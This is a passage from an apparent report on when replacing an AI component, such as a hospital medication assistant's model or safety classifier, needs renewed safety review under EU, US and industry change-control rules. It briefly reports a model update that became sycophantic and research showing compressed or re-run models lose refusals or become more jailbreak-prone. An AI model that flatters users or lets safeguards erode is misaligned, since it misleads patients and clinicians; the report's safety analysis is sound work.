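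The test works least well when a change to one part affects another. In another of Schnurr's examples, one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and a second uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first system's provider recalibrates it under a declared plan and improves its accuracy for elderly patients. That update is probably not a substantial modification, but the second system now receives scores it was never validated on, so it may perform worse even though its own provider has changed nothing. The medication assistant's classifier has the same problem whenever the language model changes. If the two parts come from different companies, it isn't clear under the Act who must reassess the combination.

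If the hospital itself makes a substantial modification, it becomes the legal provider of the modified system and must arrange the new assessment. Moving the assistant to a compressed model on the hospital's own computers could count as such a modification. The original provider would have to supply information and technical access. Schnurr finds no direct duty on the hospital to tell the original provider about the change, so the two should settle this in their contract.

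### Plans that the provider approves itself

A provider that describes many future changes in its initial assessment will need fewer new assessments later. Schnurr calls this a strategic choice. For most stand-alone high-risk systems, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so it can both write and accept a broad plan. A medical device that needs third-party assessment would get more scrutiny.

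Schnurr warns that providers might stop improving their systems if too many updates count as substantial modifications. This concern is reasonable, but small losses can add up over several updates that each stay within the plan. Schnurr suggests checking periodically whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification, although he thinks the Commission should weigh the benefit of these checks against the extra work.

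### When an updated system is still the same system

Ferrario (2026) argues in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* that the AI Act already contains a rule for deciding whether an updated system is still the same one. The conformity assessment defines the system, and a substantial modification legally makes it a different one.

Ferrario gives the example of software that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease, the supplier retrains it overnight for about a month, adds fairness constraints and changes how it explains its decisions. Accuracy remains stable, and the supplier insists the system is the same, but many clinicians disagree. Ferrario holds that a system stays the same if its function, its list of requirements for trustworthy performance, and its overall level of performance against that list do not change. The new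 fairness constraints change the list, so the hospital has a new system unless the supplier planned for them.

This account rightly covers more than accuracy, but reviewers would have trouble applying it literally. Almost any retraining changes performance slightly, so reviewers would need a tolerated margin, as in an equivalence test. Ferrario also combines the requirements into one overall level, so small gains in some could hide a serious decline in another. He presents the account as a way to make such judgements open to audit, not as a tested compliance procedure.

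Ferrario also finds that the Act has no test of its own for whether two systems in use at the same time count as the same. If the hospital wanted to replace its classifier with another company's product that had already passed an assessment, the Act would not help it decide how much of the evidence for one product applies to the other. Ferrario would compare the two products' functions and requirements, and a difference in speed, for example, would count only if speed were a requirement. As with critical characteristics, the result depends on how well someone specified the requirements beforehand.

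An update that needs no new approval can still leave even expert users unable to explain why the same input now gives a different result, a problem discussed in *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026). The AI Act permits many such updates without a new assessment, although they change how far people should trust the system. Ferrario and Hatherley argue that users would soon stop reading if suppliers announced every change, so they propose thresholds for deciding which changes to disclose, and to whom. The hospital could use such thresholds even for updates within an approved plan, to decide which new weaknesses to tell its pharmacists about.

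### The EU Code's "similarly safe or safer" test

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". These are the most capable models, which could cause harm on a large scale, for example by helping people build biological weapons. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake et al., 2025) is a voluntary code that companies can use to help show that they comply. Its safety chapter sets out something close to a test of equivalence. A company may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an older reference model, which reduces the company's duties.

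The reference model has to qualify first. Either it has completed the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result and a report to the EU's AI Office, or it was on the market before the Code's publication. The company must know enough about its design, capabilities and safeguards, and have no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The company then checks three conditions, separately for each systemic risk:

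1. After going through the possible risks, it does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause this kind of harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on any of the relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard a minor increase in capability that does not materially raise the risk.
3. It knows of no difference in design, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is materially higher.

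A lower score is better here because the benchmarks measure abilities that could be dangerous. The hospital couldn't use this condition for its medication assistant, because a model that knew less about drugs would pass.

If a model meets the conditions for a risk, the company does not have to get independent outside evaluators to test it for that risk before release or give them free access to do so afterwards. If the model meets them for every identified risk, the company can also skip the report updates that its most capable models otherwise need every six months. It doesn't have to publish a summary of its report on a similarly safe model either. The company still has to identify the risks, run the benchmarks and justify its conclusion to the AI Office. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another one or take on the full duties.

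The Code compares individual versions of models, so a fine-tuned version, or one with different safeguards, needs its own comparison even if the model's name stays the same. The second condition is judged by benchmarks, and the other two by what the company foresees and knows about the model's behaviour and construction. The comparison is one-way, like Liskov and Wing's rules for software. A safer model may replace a less safe one, but not the other way round.

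Relying on known differences is risky because the less a company looks for differences, the fewer it will know about. Samwald and colleagues partly address this by requiring a safety margin for measurement error and missing information, but they don't specify how large it should be. A reference model from before the Code may also never have gone through the full assessment. It isn't clear whether a model that passed as similarly safe can become the reference for the next one. If it can, small increases in risk could add up to a large one.

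The Code also requires a company to update its report on a model already on the market if it has reason to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. This could happen because more training, new tools or more computing power have materially changed what the model can do or tends to do. If a deliberate change by the company caused this, the company must finish the update and a full risk assessment before releasing the change. This rule would cover a new reward component if it materially changed the model's behaviour. A model with a weaker classifier could fail the third condition of the similarity test even if its weights were identical.

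### Software changes in US medical devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears many medical devices through a 510(k) submission, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one legally on the market. After clearance, the manufacturer needs a new 510(k) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use. The manufacturer decides whether a change requires a new submission, and records its reasons if it decides not to submit.

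The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change to an Existing Device* (2017) contains a flowchart for this decision. A manufacturer generally needs no new submission for a change that only strengthens cybersecurity or only returns the device to its cleared specification. It probably does need one if the change creates a risk of significant harm that the cleared device does not effectively control, adds or alters a safeguard against such harm, or could significantly affect clinical performance directly linked to the intended use.

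If the medication assistant were a cleared device, the manufacturer would have to consider whether replacing the safety classifier could affect the device's safeguards, and whether replacing the language model could affect its clinical performance. Both questions are about what the change could do, so an unchanged average score wouldn't excuse the manufacturer from answering them.

Submitting a new 510(k) for every quarterly update would be slow. Since 2022, Congress has allowed the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission. Ferrario and Hatherley describe such plans using an earlier FDA framework with two elements, but the FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software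 Functions* (2025), has three.

| Part of the plan | What it contains | What the medication assistant's plan might contain |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes the manufacturer intends to make | Quarterly retraining on new orders from the same kinds of patient, with the same rewards |
| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will manage data, retrain, test and release each change, with pass marks set in advance | A test on 12,400 new orders with a margin of 0.5 points, separate limits for severe errors, and a staged release |
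| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others, and how the protocol controls the risks | New weaknesses that pharmacists don't know about, and errors that the existing classifier misses |

The FDA expects a plan to describe a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify and validate, and the device must stay within its intended use. If a new version fails a test in the protocol, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. Significant changes to the plan itself generally need a new submission.

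The maker of a later device may claim equivalence to one that has a plan. As a safeguard against drift, it must compare its device with the version the FDA cleared, without any changes made later under the plan.

Under both the EU and US schemes, a manufacturer's future changes can be approved in advance. The schemes differ mainly in who checks the plan for those changes. The FDA reviews it before the manufacturer can use it, whereas in the EU the provider of a stand-alone system can often approve its own plan.

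### Whether a plan could cover a new foundation model

The table above assumes that the manufacturer retrains its own model. Many companies build products on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company trains and updates. These manufacturers can't describe how the developer will choose the next model's data or rewards, and may learn little about them afterwards. A plan that allowed "the latest model from the same supplier" would specify the model only by its label, and it is hard to see how the FDA could judge the plan's risks in advance.

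A much narrower plan might work. The manufacturer could limit it to fixed versions from one supplier, with the same inputs, the same three kinds of advice and the same intended use. The protocol could require the manufacturer to compare each new version with the original baseline on new orders, search for dangerous negative flips, retest the classifier on the new model's mistakes, and be able to restore the old version. The manufacturer would also need a contract requiring the supplier to give notice of changes and keep the old version available during testing.

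The tests in a plan's protocol cover only the risks its writers foresaw, so they can miss unexpected differences between a new foundation model and the old one. The argument for accepting such a plan is strongest when the model has a narrow task and its outputs are easy to check. For a medication assistant that writes free text, a plan could reasonably cover small updates to the same model, while a new generation of models would go back to the FDA for review.

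### Aircraft and road vehicles

US aviation law divides design changes into minor and major. A change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major. A company that wants to make a major change to another company's aircraft design needs a supplemental type certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and must show that the altered aircraft meets the applicable requirements. If the change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate the design almost from the beginning, the company needs a new type certificate instead.

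A supplemental type certificate covers the modification and its effect on the original design, so the applicant can't get one by testing only the new part.

Under UN Regulation 156, a road vehicle manufacturer can give the software behind an approved function, such as steering, an identification number called an RXSWIN, where the X stands for the number of the UN regulation concerned. The manufacturer must change the RXSWIN when a software change leads to an extended or new approval. An inspector can read it through the vehicle's standard diagnostic port. The manufacturer must also record which software versions belong to each RXSWIN, with data for checking that nobody has altered them.

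A number like the RXSWIN would have been useful in the GM ignition-switch case, where a changed part kept its old number. But the RXSWIN changes only if someone recognises that an update affects the approval. The manufacturer judges this first, under an update-management process that an authority has audited. The certificate for that process lasts at most three years. If the manufacturer wrongly decides that a retrained model does not affect the approval, the number stays the same, although the more detailed record should still show that the software changed.

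### California's law and developers' own frameworks

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model of this kind or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. A large developer must include a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks.

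The law does not define "substantially modified", so each large developer decides when a modification is big enough to require a new report. The developer must explain its rule in its published safety framework, so the public can criticise a weak one.

Such rules have usually depended on how much more capable a model has become. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company has since rewritten, required a comprehensive assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed this way. A model met that standard if its improvement in risk-relevant tests was equivalent to at least four times as much effective computing power, or if it had accumulated six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Because the comparison was with the last fully assessed model, a series of small updates could not go unassessed indefinitely.

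The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers new or updated deployments that could plausibly reach a dangerous capability level for which the company has no adequate safeguards report. One example is an incremental update that is unexpectedly capable. Another is a change in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, if that means the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. In that case the model itself may be unchanged, as the software was on Ariane 5.

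Capability triggers suit risks such as cyberattacks, where a more capable model can do more damage. But they can miss an update that makes a model behave worse without making it more capable. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 might well not have set off such a trigger, since its fault was sycophancy. For the medication assistant, a trigger based on behaviour would be more useful than one based on computing power.

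### Triggers, decisions and evidence compared

| Scheme | Trigger for new assessment or approval | Who decides | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or an unplanned new purpose | The provider first; an outside body for some systems; authorities can enforce | A new conformity assessment, reusing evidence that still applies |
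| EU Code of Practice | Reason to believe that the case for the model's safety no longer holds | The company, which reports to the AI Office | A full risk assessment, with fewer outside checks if the model is similarly safe or safer |
| FDA, new 510(k) | A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change in intended use | The manufacturer decides whether to submit; the FDA decides on clearance | Evidence of substantial equivalence to a legally marketed device |
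| FDA, change control plan | A change outside the plan, or one that fails the plan's tests | The FDA approves the plan; the manufacturer applies it | Results that meet the pass marks in the protocol |
| FAA, supplemental type certificate | A major change to another company's aircraft design | The FAA | Proof that the altered aircraft meets the applicable requirements |
| UN Regulation 156 | A software update that affects an approved function | The manufacturer first, under an audited process; the authority grants any new approval | An assessment of the update's effects, and records of the software versions |
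| California's SB 53 | A new frontier model or a substantially modified one | The developer, under its published framework | A public transparency report, with a risk summary from large developers |
| Developers' frameworks | Usually a large enough gain in capability, or a new way of using the model | The developer | Capability tests, and evidence that the safeguards are adequate |

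## Does a nominally equivalent replacement need formal review?

Laws and regulators decide when a replacement needs outside approval, but the hospital and its supplier still have to decide what to check themselves. The argument for looking at every replacement, including one that the supplier calls equivalent, has four premises:

1. Safety evidence concerns how a particular part behaves in a particular system.
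2. A shared label does not establish shared behaviour.
3. Someone therefore has to check whether the old evidence applies to the new part.
4. Other people can rely on that check only if a competent person made it and recorded it.

If all four premises are true, every replacement needs at least screening, a short first check to decide whether it needs full review. The argument doesn't show that every replacement needs full review, because checking whether the old evidence still applies can take minutes. If the hospital copies its model to a second, identical server, staff can compare the checksums and settings and run a few stored orders. Repeating the whole safety assessment would mostly reproduce the existing evidence.

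### Safeguards that limit the harm

An engineer could object that some safety evidence doesn't depend on the part being replaced. Suppose a simple program at the hospital looks up the maximum dose of each drug and blocks anything higher. The safety case includes the claim that no dose above the maximum gets past this program. That claim could hold whichever language model wrote the advice, so the hospital could change models often without weakening its protection against these overdoses.

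This is a good objection for harms that the safeguard covers, if the safeguard doesn't depend on the model. The dose program can't detect a missed allergy or a dose that is too low. It also has to find the dose in the model's text, so new wording could make it fail. A safety classifier is usually even less independent, because it may miss more of the new model's errors than of the old one's. Strong safeguards are therefore a reason for a lighter review, but someone has to confirm that they cover the likely harms and still work with the new component.

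### Labels that fix the weights

A hash is much more informative than a product name because it identifies the exact weights, but two copies with the same hash can still behave differently. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) kept the weights, prompts, settings and hardware the same and changed only the inference engine, the software that runs the model. One small reasoning model solved 78.5% of a set of school maths problems with one engine and 61.9% with another. Its vulnerability to prompts designed to defeat its safety training varied by 8.9 percentage points.

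Pape and colleagues traced the differences partly to the engines' default settings, which an operator can correct, and partly to rounding. Keeping the same engine may not prevent differences either. According to *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), changing one calculation routine inside a single engine altered the text on 39–55% of prompts.

Altered text isn't necessarily worse, and some models are much more stable than others. A larger model in the engine tests scored between 91.7% and 91.8% on the same maths problems with every engine. So if the hash matches, the hospital doesn't need to investigate the weights. If the engine, its version and its settings also match, a short test should usually be the only other check needed.

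### Automated comparison

Computers can compare two components on thousands of cases overnight, so most replacements may not need human review. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) built an automatic screen for compressed models based on how much the wording of their refusals changes. Of 45 compressed copies, it flagged all ten risky ones for direct safety tests and classed 23 as low-risk, which would have avoided about half of the testing. But Kadadekar set the cutoff using the same 45 copies, and with only ten risky copies, the screen's true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 72%. Anyone who uses the screen with different software also has to recalibrate it.

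Automatic scoring can also raise false alarms. Kadadekar's *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) examined whether processing several requests at once changes which ones a model refuses. Of 63 apparent changes that Kadadekar read by hand, only 17 were real. Many of the others were refusals worded differently.

Automating the check works well, but a competent person still has to choose the cases, set the tolerance and decide what happens if the new part fails. The hospital could do this once for a whole class of updates, and most of them might then need no human attention unless a result fell outside the limits.

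### Competent reviewers and the cost of their time

An example from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) shows why a competent person should judge whether a replacement is equivalent. Pressure transmitters on a high-pressure gas line leaked soon after installation. Someone had assumed that they were replacements in kind because they measured the same range as the old ones, but their bodies had a different pressure rating. AIChE points out that a specialist can often answer that question quickly.

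However, specialists' time is limited. In *Common Failures in Management of Change*, Clarke (2019) draws on nearly 25 years as a risk engineer in the insurance industry. Some of his clients required a full hazard study for every change and ended up with huge backlogs. He says this usually leads to small changes being made with no scrutiny at all.

*Keys to Avoid Making A Dog's Breakfast Out of Your MOC System* (Tew, Waugh and colleagues, 2014) describes similar problems at an Irving Oil refinery in Canada. Staff started about 500 change requests a quarter, roughly eight every working day, and the same few experts had to review most of them. This could cause backlogs and "rubber stamping". Some staff labelled ordinary changes as emergencies to get faster approval, avoided reviewers who might object, or made changes before anyone had approved them. Bennett, in *But We're Only... (Do we really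 need to do an MOC?)*, reports that even managers sometimes look for ways around the formal procedure. These accounts come from experienced practitioners, but none measures how often such evasion happens or how much harm it does.

Delaying a safety improvement can kill people. Honeywell had known since 2007 that a gasket material at its plant in Geismar, Louisiana, was prone to corrosion, according to Safety+Health's *Safety board urges chemical industry to follow through on corrective actions*. The company evaluated replacing the gaskets but chose to wait until later maintenance or until they failed. In October 2021, one failed, and hydrogen fluoride sprayed a worker, who died. Managers there had also approved a replacement for a worn reboiler shell but had not bought or installed it when the reboiler exploded in January 2023, as Chemical Processing reports in *Explosion at Honeywell Plant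 Occurred Two Years After Replacement Recommendation, CSB Reports*.

These cases are weak evidence against review, because the company had already evaluated or approved both changes and then failed to carry them out promptly. They do show that keeping an old part is also a decision with risks. The hospital could compare the risks of reviewing and waiting like this:

harm avoided by review = chance that the new part is faulty × harm it would do before anyone noticed × share of such faults that the review catches

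harm from waiting = harm that the new part would prevent each day × days of review

The hospital's classifier has a known gap that lets through two dangerous pieces of advice a day. Suppose its replacement would close the gap but has a 5% chance of a fault that would let through 600 others before anyone noticed. A two-day screening that catches half of such faults would prevent 15 pieces of dangerous advice on average, but the old classifier would let through 4 during the delay. A 60-day review that catches 90% would prevent 27, but 120 would get through in the meantime. The chance of a fault would have to be almost 50% before the long review prevented more dangerous advice overall. But if the new classifier's only advantage were that it was cheaper to run, waiting would not harm patients and the longer review would be safer, unless it kept the reviewers from more urgent work.

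### Exempt, grade or reassess

People who accept that changes can be dangerous still disagree about how many replacements to review. AIChE's *Introduction to Management of Change* recommends reviewing genuine changes but not replacements in kind. GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems* quotes a US standard that exempts like-for-like replacements even in safety instrumented systems, which automatically bring a process to a safe state when something goes wrong. The exemption leaves reviewers more time for genuine changes.

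Exempting equivalent replacements from review is safe only if the specification lists every property that matters and the person fitting the part can tell whether it qualifies. ABS Group's *Change Identification Issue* gives the example of a site that defined replacement in kind as the use of "similar or better" materials. The maintenance department fitted a stiffer gasket without a review because it would last longer. The gasket didn't seal properly at the usual bolt tightness, and toxic gas escaped. Someone has to examine a part to know that it is exempt, so this approach already includes a kind of screening, although it may be hasty and leave no record.

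Clarke would instead match the depth of the review to the change, possibly with a points system based on the hazards involved. That works only if easy-to-find facts, such as what changed and what depends on it, indicate the risk reasonably well. It also needs competent, honest screeners. At the Irving Oil refinery, the people who gave initial approval often skipped the checklist for deciding whether a change needed a formal risk assessment. Others chose the wrong type of change on the form, which could send it to the wrong reviewers. Managers who vary the depth of review therefore need to audit some of the changes that received the lightest reviews.

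The strictest approach is to reassess the system after every change. AIChE comes close to this, arguing that changes of all sizes need the same basic review process, partly to slow people down. Even so, it recommends screening to decide which specialists take part. Full reassessment requires enough reviewers and an old part that is safe enough to keep using during the review. This may suit a system that changes once every few years, but a hospital with quarterly retraining and frequent software updates would probably develop the backlogs that Clarke describes.

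Reassessment is more practical when computers can do much of the testing. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* states that any change to the company's infrastructure requires careful validation on all its hardware platforms and configurations. But rerunning the old tests finds only the faults they were designed to detect, so automatically rerunning them after every change is closer to thorough screening than to a new assessment.

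### Six hard cases

The strictest approach would require a full reassessment in all six of these cases, so the table compares only the other two.

| Replacement | If like-for-like parts are exempt | If the depth depends on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights on new hardware | No review | A short comparison on stored cases |
| Compressed copy | No review if the specification lists only accuracy | Direct safety tests, with fewer for mild compression |
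| Same training recipe, new random seed | No review if the specification names only the recipe | A statistical comparison, larger if the supplier repeated all the training |
| Next version from the same supplier | Review | A full comparison of behaviour |
| Rival's model with the same score | Review, unless the specification is just a minimum score | A full comparison, plus checks on the new supplier |
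| Last month's version, after other parts have changed | No review, because the hospital has already approved that part | Tests of the new combination |

New hardware usually needs only a short comparison. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the same models with different types and numbers of chips and different batch sizes. The standard deviation of one small reasoning model's accuracy was 9 percentage points on hard competition maths but only 1 point on a broader set of maths problems. Models that don't write out long chains of reasoning varied by less than 2 points on both sets. Calculating with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers removed nearly all of the variation.

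Skipping the comparison would still be unwise. Anthropic runs its models on three kinds of hardware under "strict equivalence standards". Yet InfoQ (2025) reports that in August and September 2025, a misconfiguration on servers with Google's TPU chips corrupted some output, and a compiler bug affected another model for almost two weeks. The comparison should also cover any safety classifier that reads the model's internal activations. For such classifiers, *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) found that the share of changed verdicts was 2 to 9 times the change in accuracy.

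Compressed copies need direct safety tests because their quality scores can be misleading. Kadadekar tested compressed copies of six small models and found nine copies whose quality scores held up while their refusals of harmful requests fell by 12–68 percentage points, including an 8-point rise in quality score for the copy with the largest drop in refusals.

A screener might grade these copies by bits per weight. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) partly supports this, since 8-bit copies changed much less than 4-bit ones. In Kadadekar's tests, none of the 16 copies with roughly five, six or eight bits had the hidden loss of refusals. But seven of the 11 copies made by two 4-bit methods had it, and another method did less damage even at about two bits, so the screener also needs to know the compression method. Reviewers with limited time could start with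 cases where the original model was nearly undecided, because *Accuracy is Not All You Need* found that those answers were the most likely to change.

A model retrained with the same recipe and a new random seed can behave differently from the original, and how much depends on which training the supplier repeats. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) found that, in small models, repeating only the later safety training barely changed which harmful prompts a model refused, while repeating all the training changed this almost as much as using different data. But *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that repeating fine-tuning, also a later stage, with the same data and settings sometimes produced models that differed substantially in how harmful their answers were, although some of that variation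 came from randomness in generating the answers.

A supplier can measure this variation by training several models with the old recipe. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) used this method and found that results varied between training runs about twice as much as the usual error bars suggested. A new model within the normal range is typical of its recipe, but it may still be less safe than the particular model the hospital approved.

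A new version from the same supplier can still behave differently from the old one. Yu and colleagues found large numbers of negative flips in some updates within one family of models. The new version therefore needs the same full comparison of behaviour as a rival's model with an equal score, unless the supplier can show that it is a small update. The rival's model needs extra work because the hospital knows less about how the new supplier trains its models, announces changes and withdraws old versions. It may also need a new prompt. An equal score is a good reason to consider the rival's model, but it doesn't reduce the amount of testing needed.

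If other parts of the system have changed, returning to last month's version of the model creates an untested combination, even though the hospital has already approved and used that version. It also may not solve the problem. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced complaints about worse responses to three changes in products such as its coding tool, while the underlying model service was unaffected. An operator who responded by restoring an older model could have left the faults in place.

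The strictest approach works badly here because a faulty new version would stay in use while reviewers reassessed the old one. The hospital could pre-approve a return to the complete old set of parts, as long as the patients and other conditions haven't changed. If it can restore only the model, it could run a short test of the new combination and finish the review afterwards. Clarke accepts deferred approval for emergency changes if the organisation returns to its normal approval process within a fixed period, usually 24 hours.

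## How to review a replacement, step by step

The depth of a review can vary with the risk, but the order of the steps should stay much the same, because each depends on the one before. The staff at Flixborough tested their pipe for leaks before anyone had asked what else it would have to withstand, so they never tested for the way it failed.

The table shows how nine steps apply to the hospital's medication assistant. The system owner is the manager responsible for the assistant in daily use, and the clinical safety officer is a senior clinician who can refuse a release. One person can hold several of the other roles, but the officer shouldn't approve an assessment they wrote.

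| Step | Person responsible | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect the change | System owner | A dated change request, stating how the hospital learned of the change |
| 2. Identify the old and new parts | Configuration manager | Two full lists of versions and settings |
| 3. Screen | Trained screener | The depth of review and the reasons for it, even if no further review is necessary |
| 4. Trace the safety claims | Safety engineer, with a pharmacist | An impact analysis that marks each claim as valid, in doubt or invalid |
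| 5. Choose and run the tests | Test lead, with a pharmacist | A plan with pass marks, dated before the results, and the results |
| 6. Authorise | Clinical safety officer | A signed decision, with any conditions |
| 7. Release in stages | System owner | A log of each stage, its share of orders and any faults |
| 8. Keep a way back | System owner | The stored old set of parts, and the result of the last rehearsal |
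| 9. Update the baseline | Configuration manager | The new baseline and the revised safety case |

The hospital may need the way back at any point during the release, so staff have to prepare it before the release begins.

### Detecting and screening a change

The easiest way to learn of a change is from the supplier, but the hospital's daily test cases or problems in use may reveal one that the supplier didn't announce. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), a paper on automated vehicles, recommends monitoring whether the assumptions in a safety argument still hold and updating the argument when an indicator goes out of bounds. If pharmacists normally override 2% of the assistant's advice and the figure rises to 4% in a week, the system owner should open a change request even if nobody has announced a change.

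*Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) derives such monitors from the safety case. If the safety case for a speech recogniser relies on training with adult voices, the system needs a monitor that detects other voices. Similarly, the hospital could count orders for children.

The configuration manager then lists everything that could differ: weights, precision, runtime, prompt, settings, classifier, threshold, and the rewards and data behind the latest training. If the supplier won't disclose an item, the list should show it as unknown, and the screener should treat it as changed. Four questions then cover most of the screening:

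1. Which items differ between the two lists?
2. Which programs, people or other AI parts use this part's output?
3. Will the new part face the same inputs and conditions?
4. What is the worst harm a fault could do, and would an independent safeguard stop it?

If the replacement is identical to the old component and the conditions are the same, a short run of stored cases is enough. A new runtime needs targeted tests. New weights from retraining, a new classifier or a new group of patients needs a full review.

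*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI systems that control robots and other machines, recommends an impact analysis for every safety-relevant change, including fine-tuning and model replacement. It similarly distinguishes minor changes, which may then need only targeted tests, from changes to core behaviour or exposure to hazards, which may need a renewed evaluation of the system. The survey doesn't classify model replacement as one or the other, but a replacement is hard to call minor before anyone has compared the new model's behaviour with the old one's.

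### Change impact analysis

IEC 61508, the standard for safety-related electronic systems, defines impact analysis as working out how a change to one function or component will affect others, in the same system or elsewhere. Myklebust, Stålhane and colleagues point out in *Change Impact Analysis as required by safety standards, what to do?* that IEC 61508 and several other standards require this analysis without explaining how to do it. This lets developers and assessors agree on what each case needs, but leaves companies new to the work "totally in the dark".

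Myklebust and colleagues suggest starting with traceability records, which link each requirement to the code, tests and earlier analyses that depend on it. The team uses these records to list what has to change, then assesses the risks (including the risk of doing nothing) and plans the checks. The team needs people who know the code, the testing, the users and the field of application. Some manufacturers have lost months or even years because their impact analysis was inadequate.

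ABB, which supplies industrial safety systems, advises in *Should Functional Safety impact assessments be undertaken when changing a SIS?* that a competent person write the impact assessment and a second, independent person approve it. If the change could affect safety, work returns to the earliest phase of the safety lifecycle it affects. If the new model was trained with the same rewards as the old one, the hospital might return to testing. If the supplier has started to reward brevity, the hospital should go back to hazard analysis, because the model's advice could now leave things out.

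Under the 61508 Association's (2023) checklist for assessing software against IEC 61508, the configuration records should contain the details of every modification, its approval, and a justification that refers to the impact analysis. So a supplier's statement that a part is equivalent would not be enough.

ISO/PAS 8800 is the newer specification for AI in road vehicles. According to UL, a safety certification company, it handles malfunctions by tailoring clauses from three parts of ISO 26262, the standard for faults in vehicle electronics. One of these, part 8, contains that standard's change-management rules, so a carmaker replacing an AI component will probably need a change request and an impact analysis, as for any other component.

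*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) explains that ISO/PAS 8800 also requires developers to tell the team responsible for the wider system where the AI component fails to meet its safety requirements or meets them only for some inputs. After retraining, the old list of shortcomings may be out of date.

### Searching a safety case for invalid evidence

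A large safety case may contain hundreds of claims, and an engineer reading them by hand could easily miss one. Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022), in *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, propose making the safety case searchable. They draw it as a tree, with the main safety goal at the top and the evidence and assumptions at the bottom. They tag each piece of evidence and, where possible, turn it into a measurement or formula that a computer can check.

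Their example is a driverless factory vehicle that uses a camera and machine learning to brake for obstacles. The safety case claims that a false alarm, in which the vehicle brakes for an object that isn't there, is a nuisance but not a danger. That depends on whatever is following the vehicle. Somewhat simplified, the formula is:

(gap behind ≥ follower's maximum braking distance) AND (false alarm) ⇒ gap stays above zero until the vehicle has stopped

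The tags include "rear-agent", "braking distance" and "false positive". Suppose the factory buys heavier carts that need 4 metres to stop instead of 2.5, while drivers still keep a gap of 3 metres. An engineer searches for "braking distance" and finds this claim. Its condition now fails because the gap is shorter than the braking distance, so a false alarm could cause a collision. Cheng and colleagues' prototype marks such evidence in red.

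The next step depends on what the replacement has invalidated. If all the evidence is still valid, the engineer updates the stored values and closes the task, though Cheng and colleagues caution that some tests may need repeating because the argument could have gaps. If some evidence is no longer valid, the team tries to restore it, such as by collecting more data. If the argument itself no longer fits, people have to rework the case. This happens, for example, when the vehicle's new model labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes around objects, because it makes different kinds of error.

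Cheng and colleagues demonstrate the idea on one example and don't measure how many invalid claims a search would miss. A search can find only the connections that somebody tagged, and GM's engineers probably wouldn't have tagged an ignition switch with "airbag". The formula also covers only one false alarm at a time. It would still hold if a new detector raised ten times as many false alarms, even though safety during each extra alarm would depend on the driver behind keeping the right distance. A reviewer of a replacement AI part should therefore check how often the system relies on each assumption, as well as whether the assumption is true.

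Reviewers can look for such gaps by listing "defeaters", which are reasons an argument might fail. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) provides general templates for defeaters and a template for arguing that a system remains safe as it changes.

### Transfer assurance

Picardi and colleagues at the University of York want to avoid rebuilding the whole safety case whenever someone retrains a model. York's existing method, AMLAS, builds the case in six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Current practice would be to repeat all six after retraining. Under their proposal, transfer assurance, engineers keep some parts of the case fixed and reassess the others.

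The idea comes from transfer learning, in which engineers freeze most of a neural network's layers and retrain the rest. When a monitor or a developer signals a change, Picardi and colleagues expect people, not a computer, to assess its effect on the safety case and record their reasoning in a change impact report. The team may be able to restrict how the system is used instead of changing the model. If it has to retrain the model, it chooses a method that limits both the retraining and the new safety work.

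Suppose an image-recognition model has to learn a new type of object, so the team collects a small set of new pictures and relabels some old ones. The team has to show that the new pictures are suitable and the new labels accurate, but it may not have to justify the rest of the old data again.

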